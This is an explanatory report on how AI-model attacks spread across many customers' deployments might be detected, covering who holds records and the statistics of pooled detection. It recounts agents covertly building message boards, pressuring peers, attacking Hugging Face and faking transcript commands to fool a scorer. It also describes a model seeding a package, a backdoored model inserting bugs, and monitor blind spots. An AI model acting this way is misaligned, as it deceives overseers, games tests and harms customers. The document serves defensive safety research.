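# Detecting AI attacks spread across many customers' deployments

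## The parties to a deployment and what each of them sees

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large AI models and sell access to them to other organisations, which build them into products or use them for internal tasks. The same model can run in thousands of organisations at once. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and hide it. Such a model could carry out a spread attack, taking small actions in many organisations' systems that each look harmless but together do serious harm. Nobody has publicly documented a spread attack, so the evidence on whether anyone could detect one comes from related cases: people who misuse models, accidental faults, incidents inside laboratories, and industries such as banking that pool records for their own purposes.

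### The package example

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model to write code, and the model is slightly biased towards one obscure package for reading configuration files. A package is ready-made code that other people publish and maintain. Each company gives the model 20 tasks a month that call for a package of this kind. A model without this bias would pick the obscure package in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks, which is the baseline rate, or how often an action occurs when nothing is wrong. The biased model picks it in 1 of every 100.

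A single company would see the package about once every five months, in code that works. Over a year, the model would make 2.4 million such choices and pick the package in about 24,000 of them. If the companies kept the model's code, about 9,100 of them would end up with the package, compared with about 2,100 without the model's bias toward it. Whoever controls the package could then change it in a later release, and the change would reach all of these companies.

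An engineer who noticed the package would have little reason to object, because models use packages all the time. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models rely strongly on external packages where Python's built-in functions might do. *ImportSnare* (2025) reports that they also disproportionately favour a narrow set of widely used packages, and *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) cites earlier work in which models favoured particular cloud services. Lopsided totals across customers are therefore normal in AI-written code and not suspicious by themselves. A preference for an obscure package would look odd, but only to someone who could see the total across customers.

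### One request, there and back

An engineer at one of the 10,000 companies asks the model to load settings from a file. The engineer is the user, and the company is the customer, the organisation that runs the model in its own product or work. Some sources call the customer the operator or tenant. The request may pass through a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that resells access to the model on its own infrastructure. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually serves it.

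The model cannot install a package by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request for an action, which the customer's own program usually carries out. The program then sends the model a new message containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result as text. This repeats until the model's reply contains no request for an action. The program's last message therefore includes most of the history, unless the program trims it.

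In the package case, the model asks to add a name to the project's list of dependencies and to run the installer. The customer's machine downloads and installs the package, then returns a few lines of output. A developer who serves the request directly can see the package's name, the command and those few lines, but not whether a reviewer removed the package the next morning, whether the company shipped the product, or what the package did on the company's servers six months later. The developer can see effects inside the customer's systems only if someone or something feeds them back to the model as text. For example, a customer's tool can change a thousand database records and return only the word "done", which is then all the developer sees of the change.

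Anthropic does run some tools on its own servers, such as web search and a sandbox for executing code. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally runs on the customer's machine, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, sessions in its web version run on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. That machine holds a copy of the customer's code, and its outbound traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log. In these cases the developer can see much more of what an action did. But the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

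The customer has more detailed records than the developer, but only of its own company. It has the code, the reviews and the server logs, and Claude Code by default leaves 30 days of session transcripts on its machines in plain text. The user typically sees even less than the customer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a similar point about a different harm, in which a person's conversations with a chatbot drift towards dependency or delusion over months. It argues that someone reading one exchange at a time has little from which to detect the drift, while the developer can find it in aggregate data. In a spread attack, the evidence is divided between customers as well as over time.

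This report uses three units of record: sessions, accounts and customers. A session is one continuous conversation or task carried out by one running copy of the model. An account is the identity under which requests are made and billed. A customer may hold several accounts, and a firm that resells a coding assistant to 500 other companies may look to the developer like one account. An estimate of the number of customers is therefore usually a count of accounts combined with a guess about how many customers they represent.

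### Who holds the text

So far the developer has at least had the text. Often it does not, and this depends on who runs the model.

Customers who buy directly from Anthropic send their prompts to Anthropic, which by default keeps commercial Claude Code traffic for 30 days. Two services that carry another company's name work in much the same way. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles only login, access control and billing. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options for Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for models, and Anthropic operates the service under both.

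Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service, is the opposite case. AWS says it runs the models there in accounts that their developers cannot access, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model. For a model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which are more capable, AWS keeps all of them for up to 30 days and may review them, but according to its *Data retention* it does not pass them to Anthropic. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and does not share that traffic with OpenAI.

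Microsoft treats OpenAI's models in Azure similarly. It tells customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, and it does the abuse monitoring itself. It also keeps the prompts it stores for human review logically separate for each customer's resource, so even a company that holds every customer's records may not have combined them.

These arrangements change quickly. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to permit data sharing with Anthropic before they could use it. By November, AWS no longer supported such sharing. Google and Anthropic contradict each other about Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays with Google. Some direct customers have zero data retention, which means the developer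 keeps no prompts or responses after answering. Some will move to a scheme, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the monitoring records in storage the customer controls.

A developer that cannot see the full text of sessions can still receive more limited information. The version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in force before Fable 5 let AWS share classifier metrics with developers, but not content. Claude Code also sends Anthropic a small amount of information, whichever cloud platform serves the model. Before it fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname, and nothing else, to be checked against a blocklist, unless the customer turns the check off. Anthropic built this as a safety check on web addresses, and nothing suggests that it uses the hostnames to look for patterns across customers.

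### Scheming, misuse and accident

Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer and users did not intend, while misuse is a person's use of the model to cause harm. A spread attack, as defined here, originates in the model, but most of what developers have published about patterns across many requests concerns misuse.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, similarly covers a model's own undesirable actions and leaves out intentional misuse and honest mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months after public release, in which case a clean deployment record would not be enough evidence that the model was safe. It thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that earlier, clumsier failures would have given warning.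 That argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone being in a position to notice the clumsy failures. Anthropic also set aside every risk from use outside the company, because only a small group of external customers had the model. That reason does not apply to Fable 5, which is open to all Bedrock customers.

In the package example, a scheming model might favor the package because it expects to gain something from it. Someone might instead have tampered with the training data to make the model favor it, or the package's name might have appeared too often in that data. The developer would see the same code in every case.

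### Three forms of spread attack

The package example is a *repeated bias*, in which the model makes the same small departure in every deployment. The copies do not need to communicate because they all share the same bias. The bias shows up as a rate that is slightly too high.

In a *divided plan*, the model carries out different parts of the plan in different customers' deployments. For example, it writes a small change that looks like tidying for the company that maintains a software package, marks the new release as low risk for a security firm that rates packages, and adds the package to a bank's payment system. Each action is defensible, and the plan need not increase any count that a monitor might track.

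The nearest real case is one of misuse, an espionage campaign by the hacking group GTG-1002 that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other copies of Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign as a whole. Anderson draws the general lesson that a group of agents can have dangerous properties that none of its members has. The case is suggestive but incomplete evidence about plans split among unrelated customers, because the subtasks all belonged to one attacker's operation. A developer looking for a plan split among unrelated customers would not have that shared source to connect the pieces.

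A *common target* attack consists of many small actions against one outsider. Copies of the model at thousands of companies might each send a polite message to the volunteer who maintains a package, urging the same change. Each company would see only its own message. Similar behavior has occurred in testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed an open-source maintainer during a cybersecurity test, and that copies of the model in separate runs had coordinated through public code repositories. OpenAI's agents, also under evaluation, coordinated to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So copies can converge on one outside target without being instructed to. However, neither incident involved customers, and OpenAI had switched off monitoring systems for its evaluations, so the attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence about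 what a developer would catch in ordinary traffic.

When several companies hold the records, the chance of detecting an attack depends heavily on its form. Suppose four companies each hold the traffic of a quarter of the customers. The repeated bias appears at the same rate in each company's records, so any of them could in principle find it. The messages to the volunteer are spread over all four companies, but every message names the same recipient. If the three pieces of the divided plan land with customers at random, the chance that one company holds all three is only 4 × (1/4)³, or one in 16.

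### Is the developer's view necessary, and is it sufficient?

The claim that only the developer could detect a spread attack contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the developer's view is necessary, because everyone else would miss the attack. The second is that it is sufficient, so a developer with the records would find the attack.

The most obvious evidence that someone needs a view across customers comes from Anthropic, which since June 2026 has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on the ground that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". Its examples are an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, state-sponsored espionage, and data extortion. All are misuse by a person or group whose requests may share an account or a style. They support examining many requests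 together, but they do not establish that anyone must look across unrelated customers, or that the developer must do so. On Bedrock, Anthropic currently could not, because AWS has the text and Anthropic does not. At most, whoever runs the model needs this view, and even that claim is too strong if an outsider, such as the registry that distributes the package, can see the total in another way.

It looks harder to show that the developer's view is sufficient for detection, because the developer sees what the model wrote but not most of what happened as a result. Some of these gaps exist because the developer chose them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* usefully distinguishes architectures chosen to protect privacy, which legitimately limit what anyone can ask of the developer, from those chosen to avoid knowing, which evade the developer's duty. But even full records would not be enough.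 In the package example, a developer with every line of every session would have all 24,000 mentions of the package, scattered among 2.4 million ordinary choices, and would still need some reason to count that name.

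## How copies of one model could act together across customers

Separate copies of a model may act alike because they run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. The copies then share a disposition, a built-in tendency to act in a certain way, and a developer should look in its records for a common bias in what they do. Copies may also exchange information through something they can all reach, such as a public code repository. In that case, the developer should look for the messages, which have to be stored somewhere until another copy reads them.

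### One tendency in every copy

The package bias is an example of this. An investigator would find no messages between copies and no copy directing the others, and stopping the model at one company would not stop it at the other 9,999.

A tendency can also be much narrower. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ranks misaligned models by coherence, roughly the fraction of possible inputs that set off misaligned processing. A fully coherent model would pursue its bad goal in every kind of work, while a model at the other extreme would do so only occasionally, in response to a single strange prompt. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, partly because it would allow many small actions that add up or that make a larger one possible later. Coherent misalignment would also be easier to catch before release, because so many test inputs would reveal it. A narrow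 tendency is harder to find, both in tests and in totals. If the package bias applied to only 1 in 50 of the relevant tasks, the model would pick the package about 1.2 times in 1,000 overall, compared with once if it had no bias and 10 times if the bias applied to every task.

Even a narrow tendency to misbehave can show up at thousands of companies at once if the same thing triggers it in all of them. Anderson calls this environment-agent spread. Agents at many companies read the same popular websites and shared code, and one feature of that material could make them all misbehave. The affected sessions would then have that feature in common, and a developer with access to the sessions' text could search for it if it knew which sessions to compare.

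### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of copies communicating without permission. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use tools to work through a task, and meant each to work alone in an isolated computer. But the agents all installed software from one internal server. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that it could create folders on the server and that other agents could read their names, so it created a folder with a request for help as its name.

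METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

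OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's account fits the evidence better, because the agents had worked out how to compute the flags within hours of setting up the board. They thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this improved the agents' scores.

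Some agents acted against their own assigned tasks to help the others. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin their own attempts. An observer would have needed access to the board, as well as the agent's assigned task, to make sense of such behaviour.

In this case, the agents' shared disposition and their communication worked together. OpenAI replaced a compromised server on July 6, which erased an older message board. Within about two days, agents had built two new boards, and the agent that built the second did not know about the first. OpenAI attributes this habit to training, in which models learn to work with other copies through an official tool and, in rare cases, learned to improvise a channel when they did not have that tool. Erasing the messages did not remove this habit. METR also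 often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks, an advantage a human reviewer would not have.

OpenAI's staff saw traces of the communication well before the attack. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, an alert about agents probing the internal network led responders to a board, but they advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server, but the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the board or understand what it meant. The alert that led to a full investigation came on July 19 and concerned unusual requests involving login credentials. These three alerts were all about side effects rather than the messages themselves, and a quieter group of agents might not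 have caused those side effects.

All of this happened inside one developer's evaluation, not across customers. The agents shared a private server, which copies at unrelated companies would not, and they were all trying to defeat the same scorer. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which these agents had lacked. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about companies that build on the model with their own software and instructions.

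### Harmless messages that support a violation

The messages on OpenAI's board were often openly about cheating, whereas an attack spread across customers would involve pieces that look innocent. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) tested whether such pieces can jointly lead a model to break a rule. He constructed 2,520 conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages in which planted messages, each permissible alone, together supported a forbidden action such as turning off monitoring. In 1,670 of the conversations, the planted messages made the deciding model more favourable to the violation, and it came to prefer it.

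To find out which messages were responsible, Chidichimo measured the model's support for the action, h, as the logarithm of the odds that it would choose the violation over the permitted alternative, limited to between 0 and 4. Each message then gets two scores:

- necessity = h(all messages) − h(all messages except this one)
- sufficiency = h(this message alone) − h(no messages)

Suppose two messages make the same point, and either one is enough to raise h from 0 to 4. Each has a sufficiency of 4 but a necessity of 4 − 4 = 0, because removing one leaves the other, which keeps h at 4. An investigator who checks whether the violation would have happened without each message will conclude that neither caused it. Chidichimo's method therefore also tests combinations of messages to find the smallest group whose removal eliminates most of the support.

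With every message in place, the model broke the rule 93% of the time. Removing the group of messages that the method selected cut this to 6%, while removing the same number at random left it at 88%. Removing only the most necessary message left it at 45%. Where three messages duplicated one another, removing the most necessary one left the rate at 99%.

Chidichimo also let agents write their own messages. In a simulated software deployment with a rule that audit logging must stay on, the agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, most often when they had incentives to do so. In a second task, approving refunds and data exports, they never broke the rule in 1,800 decisions. Of the 485 logging violations that qualified for analysis, 61% depended on redundant messages and only 5% on messages that all had to be present. Combinations of jointly necessary messages were also hard to construct,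 and 83% of the conversations built around three such messages failed to qualify. This is weak but useful evidence that a divided plan is harder to carry out when every piece is necessary than when some are redundant.

Unlike in a spread attack, all the messages in the experiment were in one conversation. Given the full transcript and asked which messages supported the action, GPT-6 Astra picked out exactly the planted ones in 2,516 of 2,520 cases. Warning of violations in the agents' own conversations before they happened was harder. With an alarm threshold set on neutral cases, Astra caught 1% of the violations and Gemini 4 Argon caught 66%. Across customers, a monitor would have neither the complete transcript nor a known violation to work back from.

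### Misalignment that spreads after release

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that tests before release can miss a model that starts with largely benign motives and acquires dangerous ones in use. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal in a rare situation, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. If the goal is long-term, that copy has a reason to pass it on to other copies, since more copies can do more to achieve it. The model would not need to deceive its testers, because it would not yet have the goal during testing. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to a consistently hostile model, though still quite unlikely with current models.

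Copies of one model could act together across customers by changing one another's inputs, even though each copy responds only to its current input and carries nothing over from the others. A copy could leave text in shared code or on the internet, alter other copies' memory files or standing instructions, or tamper with the servers that run the model. Redwood Research's example of spread is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. This shows odd behaviour spreading through public text, but the behaviour was not at all covert.

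The Hugging Face incident is closer to what Redwood Research describes. OpenAI found agents adopting one another's goals. One paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson cautions that the board may not have changed agents' behaviour much, since they were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

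Redwood Research wants companies to treat spread as a separate danger in their risk reports and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment. It found no discussion of the problem in the documents that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had published with their recent models, and named Anthropic's Mythos Preview update as the exception. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had already included a section on it.

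In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic argues that a complicated plan, or text that makes copies misbehave, is unlikely to reach many copies unseen. Inside the company, copies can communicate only through text such as code and internal messages, which automated monitors or employees read, and recent models often struggle to encode messages in ways that monitors cannot decipher. If such material reached hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic expects that someone would come across it. In the OpenAI incident, people did come across such material, but the attack still happened. OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than those Anthropic has in mind. Its monitors flagged the activity when it later replayed the incident, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. Still, Anthropic's argument also requires that the person who notices the material understands it and can stop the attack.

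The argument also mainly concerns copies used inside Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that copies could exchange plans on the open internet, where fewer people are watching, but rated that risk low because Mythos Preview had a limited release. The argument doesn't cover a bias repeated in every copy, because such a bias doesn't have to spread from one copy to another.

### How likely developers think it is

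Anthropic's published ratings show that during 2026 it has become less confident that the risk from its models is very low. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals and put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models, and was only moderately confident that the model would not attempt the harms Anthropic had considered. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating to "low rather than very low", citing its uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

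The August report behind that change distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, from misalignment that depends on context. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and, with less confidence, expects little harm from the context-dependent kind. Zvi broadly accepts both judgements for present models but doubts that the distinction is reassuring, because the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice such misalignment. Models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it looked back after OpenAI's disclosures.

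None of these ratings estimates the chance of an attack spread across ordinary customers. The August report examines eight ways a model could contribute to catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the two outside Anthropic concern other AI companies and major governments, so the list does not include a case like a biased package at 9,100 ordinary firms.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The combination may be rare, but customers routinely give models impossible tasks.

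### Reasons to doubt that copies would act together

Copies at different customers share no memory, which is a serious obstacle to dividing a plan among them because they need some way to pass on instructions. Files can partly replace memory. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The pre-release audit missed this model, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. A file like that would normally belong to one customer, so copies at different companies would need a public place to exchange messages. Copies have used such places in tests, as Mythos 5 did with public code repositories, and Chidichimo cites agents on web-research tasks that swapped answers through public wikis despite restrictions on writing to the internet. A developer with access to the copies' text could see one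 write the message and another read it, and the wiki's owner could also see the message.

Customers also give their copies different work, whereas the agents at OpenAI had closely related problems. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. But many agents with different targets still worked together because they expected the same scorer to judge them all. The package bias requires even less overlap between customers' work, only that each company sometimes needs to read a configuration file.

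Small harms spread across many customers may also never add up to much. Anthropic argues this about a model that quietly does poor work on safety research. The model would have to underperform very often to do real damage, and researchers who use it every day would probably notice, so greater harm would be more likely to be detected. This argument is persuasive inside one company where people watch the quality of the work. It fails across customers if nobody adds up the harm. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of bad actions, but the package does no harm until someone changes it for every company at once.

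The remaining reason to doubt this threat is Anthropic's judgement that its models lack coherent hidden goals. That judgement is probably right for now, and it makes a patient, deliberate spread attack less likely. It gives less reassurance about copies that go wrong together for some other reason. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and Anderson points out that a safety argument built on the absence of lasting hidden goals does not cover such cases. So far, though, it has been easy to tell what agents without a hidden goal are doing. Those at OpenAI discussed their cheating at length in their written reasoning. In the cases METR saw where they did try to conceal things, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained commands faked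 in this way, all apparently small tests.

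## What pooled records reveal that one customer's records cannot

A developer can count every package name, kind of command and message recipient across all customers, and so find an obscure package it had no reason to suspect. Some spread attacks that no single customer could find become obvious in these pooled counts. The counts help much less against an attack on a few customers, and they make a plan divided among customers even harder to find.

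### How pooling strengthens a weak signal

Suppose the model takes n actions for one customer, and each action has a chance p of being some event of interest, such as the choice of a particular package. Without an attack, the customer should expect about np events, give or take a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is the typical size of chance variation. An attack that raises the chance by d adds nd events on average. Dividing the extra events by the standard deviation gives the amount that the attack adds to the customer's score:

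d√n / √(p(1 − p))

An unaffected customer's score averages zero. It exceeds 2 about 2% of the time, and 5 about once in 3.5 million.

If the model carries out 1,000 actions a month for a customer, with a baseline rate of 1%, an attack that adds 0.1 percentage points would raise the average monthly count from 10 events to 11. The count varies by about 3 anyway, so the attack adds only 0.32 to the score. A customer that investigated whenever the score passed 2 would do so in 2.3% of months without the attack and 4.6% of months with it.

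Pooling the records of N such customers multiplies the number of actions by N and the score by √N. With 10,000 customers, the model takes 10 million actions a month, of which about 100,000 would be events without the attack. The attack adds 10,000 more, and the standard deviation is 315, so the score is about 32, far too high to be plausibly due to chance.

The gain comes from having more data, and whose data they are doesn't matter much. A cloud platform with a quarter of the customers would get a score of 16. Pooling about 250 customers would give a score of 5 within a month, while one customer would need 20 years of its own records and would replace the model many times in that period. A very large customer with 250,000 actions a month could detect the attack from its own records. This weakens the claim that only the developer could detect a repeated bias, though most customers are much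 smaller.

The biased package would be even easier to find. In one month, the 10,000 companies would choose it about 2,000 times instead of 200, for a score of 127. If the bias applied to only 1 in 50 of the relevant tasks, the pooled score would be about 2.5 after a month, which would be easy to dismiss, but nearly 9 after a year.

The developer's choice of what to count matters as much as how many customers it pools. A hundred extra events add 0.3 to the score in a category that normally has 100,000 events, but 10 in a category that normally has 100. A count of all package installations could therefore miss a bias that a separate count for each package would catch. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in tendencies such as accepting shutdown, reports that a single overall score would have missed one change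 because the change was concentrated in particular dimensions.

The formula also assumes that actions are independent, which they often are not. An agent that has chosen a package for a project will probably use it again in the next task. If every choice were repeated ten times, 10 million actions would contain only as much information as a million, and the score of 32 would fall to 10. That is still plenty, but a score of 5 would fall to 1.6.

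### When the attack reaches only a few customers

Pooling helps much less if most customers are unaffected, because they add chance variation but no events from the attack. If K of the N customers are affected, the pooled score is K/√N times the score of one affected customer. With 100 affected out of 10,000, the attack adds 100 events to a total that varies by 315, so the pooled score is 0.32, the same as one affected customer's score. With 40 affected, it is 0.13.

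The developer can do better by keeping the customers' scores separate and comparing them. The simplest test uses only the largest score. But among 10,000 unaffected customers, the largest score exceeds 4.4 in about 5% of months, so a single customer's score has to be very high before it suggests an attack.

A more sensitive approach is to check whether more customers have fairly high scores than chance would explain. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops this idea from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and called this higher criticism.

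Suppose an attack adds 2.5 to the scores of 40 out of 10,000 customers. The pooled score rises by only 1, but the expected number of customers scoring above 3.5 rises from about 2.3 to about 8.6. That many high scores would be suspicious even if none of them stood out alone.

Nobody knows beforehand which cutoff will show the excess, so Donoho and Jin's test tries many. It converts each customer's score into a p-value, the chance that an unaffected customer would score at least that high. With the p-values in ascending order, and q(i) as the i-th smallest, the statistic is the largest value over i of

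√N × (i/N − q(i)) / √(q(i)(1 − q(i)))

The numerator compares the share of customers whose p-values are at most q(i) to the share that chance would produce, and the denominator scales the difference by its expected variation. One application Donoho and Jin had in mind was detecting a bioweapon early, when a few places have slightly raised rates of a symptom but no single place's rate is alarming yet.

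There is a limit to how weak an effect any such test can find. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits it to Yuri Ingster and, independently, to Jin. Write the number of affected customers as N^(1 − β), and the amount the attack adds to each one's score as √(2r ln N). As N grows, detection becomes certain if r is above a boundary and impossible if it is below:

- for β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is r = β − 1/2
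- for β between 3/4 and 1, it is r = (1 − √(1 − β))²

Higher criticism reaches this boundary without being given β or r. The largest-score test's boundary follows the second formula for the whole range of β, so the test matches higher criticism when very few customers are affected but is worse otherwise. With 10,000 customers, the two tests have the same boundary when ten or fewer are affected. With 40 affected, β is about 0.6, and the boundary is about 1.36 standard deviations per affected customer, compared with 1.58 for the largest-score test. Donoho and Jin also show that methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false, have the same boundary as the largest-score test. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) extends these results from continuous scores to counts, the data a developer would have.

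These limits apply as the number of customers approaches infinity, and 10,000 is too few for them to be a reliable guide. If the attack adds 1.36 to each of 40 customers' scores, the most informative cutoff in Donoho and Jin's analysis is twice that, about 2.7. Roughly 33 unaffected customers would exceed this cutoff, give or take 6, and the attack would add about 3 more, too few for any test to detect the attack reliably. At its own limit of 1.58, the largest-score test would detect the attack only about 13% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

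Simulations confirm that detection is harder at practical sample sizes than the theory predicts. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, simulated effects somewhat above the boundary and found a low chance of detection (low power) over a wide range, even with a million units. The choice between two tests that are equally good in theory mattered more than having a hundred times as much data.

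One of those tests was higher criticism. The other, the Berk–Jones test, tries the same cutoffs but measures how improbable each excess is instead of dividing by a standard deviation. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, compared them at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Units tested | Average number affected | Average effect on each score | Power of higher criticism | Power of Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
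| 5,000 | 5 | 4.0 | 71% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 3.0 | 53% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 400 | 1.0 | 5% | 81% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 3.0 | 51% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 150 | 2.0 | 17% | 68% |

In the last row, the theoretical boundary is only about 0.54, so higher criticism usually failed on an effect nearly four times as large. It failed because one unaffected unit with a very small p-value can make the statistic very large. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) puts the alarm threshold at about 10 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 30 for a rate of 0.1%. This is a serious drawback for a developer that runs many tests and therefore needs strict thresholds. Ignoring p-values below 1/N lowers the thresholds to about 4 and 5, but that version is much worse at finding a handful of strongly affected units.

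Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, compared tests on 10,000 simulated units. The plain sum performed best when many units were weakly affected, and higher criticism performed best when very few were strongly affected, with the largest score close behind. An exact version of Berk–Jones performed best between these extremes. A developer does not know which situation it is in, so it should probably run a sum, a Berk–Jones test and a largest-score test together and accept slightly more false alarms.

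However, as Li and Siegmund point out, one can be confident that some units are affected without being able to identify them. In the example with nearly nine customers above the cutoff of 3.5, two or three would be above it by chance, and more than 30 of the 40 affected customers would be below it. Investigators who checked the records of customers above the cutoff would examine some unaffected customers and miss most of the affected ones.

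### When the baseline moves

In practice, the developer has to estimate the baseline rate from earlier records, and the rate changes over time, though the examples so far have treated it as fixed and known. Suppose that, during the earlier attack that adds 100 events in 100 customers' deployments, a model update also raises every customer's rate from 1% to 1.01%. The update adds 1,000 events and produces a score of 3.2 by itself. Ten times as much data would contain 10,000 extra events from the update and 1,000 from the attack. The developer would be more certain that something had changed but still couldn't tell whether an attack had contributed.

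Differences between models can be thousands of times larger than a drift of 0.01 points. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from a firm that sells benchmarks to software vendors, gave the same prompts to five Claude models. When asked to add caching, which keeps recent results ready for reuse, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 16 of 28 cases (57%), though the samples are small. Even Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, chose the exact same tool only 80% of the time.

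The baseline can also change when the model stays the same. In that benchmark, the most popular choice in 13 of 20 categories depended on the type of project. Suppose the model picks a package in 2% of tasks in Python projects and 1% elsewhere. If Python's share of the traffic rises by one percentage point, the overall rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, the same increase as in the update above. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further causes, including new kinds of users and changes in the documents a model retrieves.

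Apart from its records, the developer has the advantage of knowing when it changed the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies of commercial models that changed without notice to their users. A customer that saw a jump in its own counts might not know about the update. But the date does not help the developer identify an attack that came with the update, because a bias acquired in training appears on the same day as every innocent change in the model's behavior. If the developer then uses the new model's first month as the baseline, the baseline will include the bias. Staged releases can partly help, because they let the developer compare the old and new models on similar work at the same time.

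Comparing customers with one another helps when the attack reaches only a few of them. The 0.01-point drift adds 0.03 to each customer's score, which would raise the number of customers above 3 from about 13.5 to 15. The attack that adds 2.5 to the scores of 40 customers would put about 12 more customers above 3. The developer could also subtract the average score from every customer's score. This removes a uniform drift completely, but it would also remove an attack that affects all 10,000 customers equally. Such an attack looks the same in the counts as a harmless change of habit, so somebody has to look at what the package does to tell them apart.

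Uneven drift is harder to remove. An update that changes only the model's Python habits would raise scores only at Python customers, much as a selective attack would. Donoho and Jin's 2014 review describes a related problem in genetics, where scores vary more than theory predicts even when there is no real effect. They standardised the scores to correct for this, but the results still depended on how they calculated significance. For one set of leukaemia data, simulations based on theory gave a p-value of about 0.00005, while reshuffling the data gave about 0.01. A developer that relied on p-values from theory would raise false alarms far more often than it expected.

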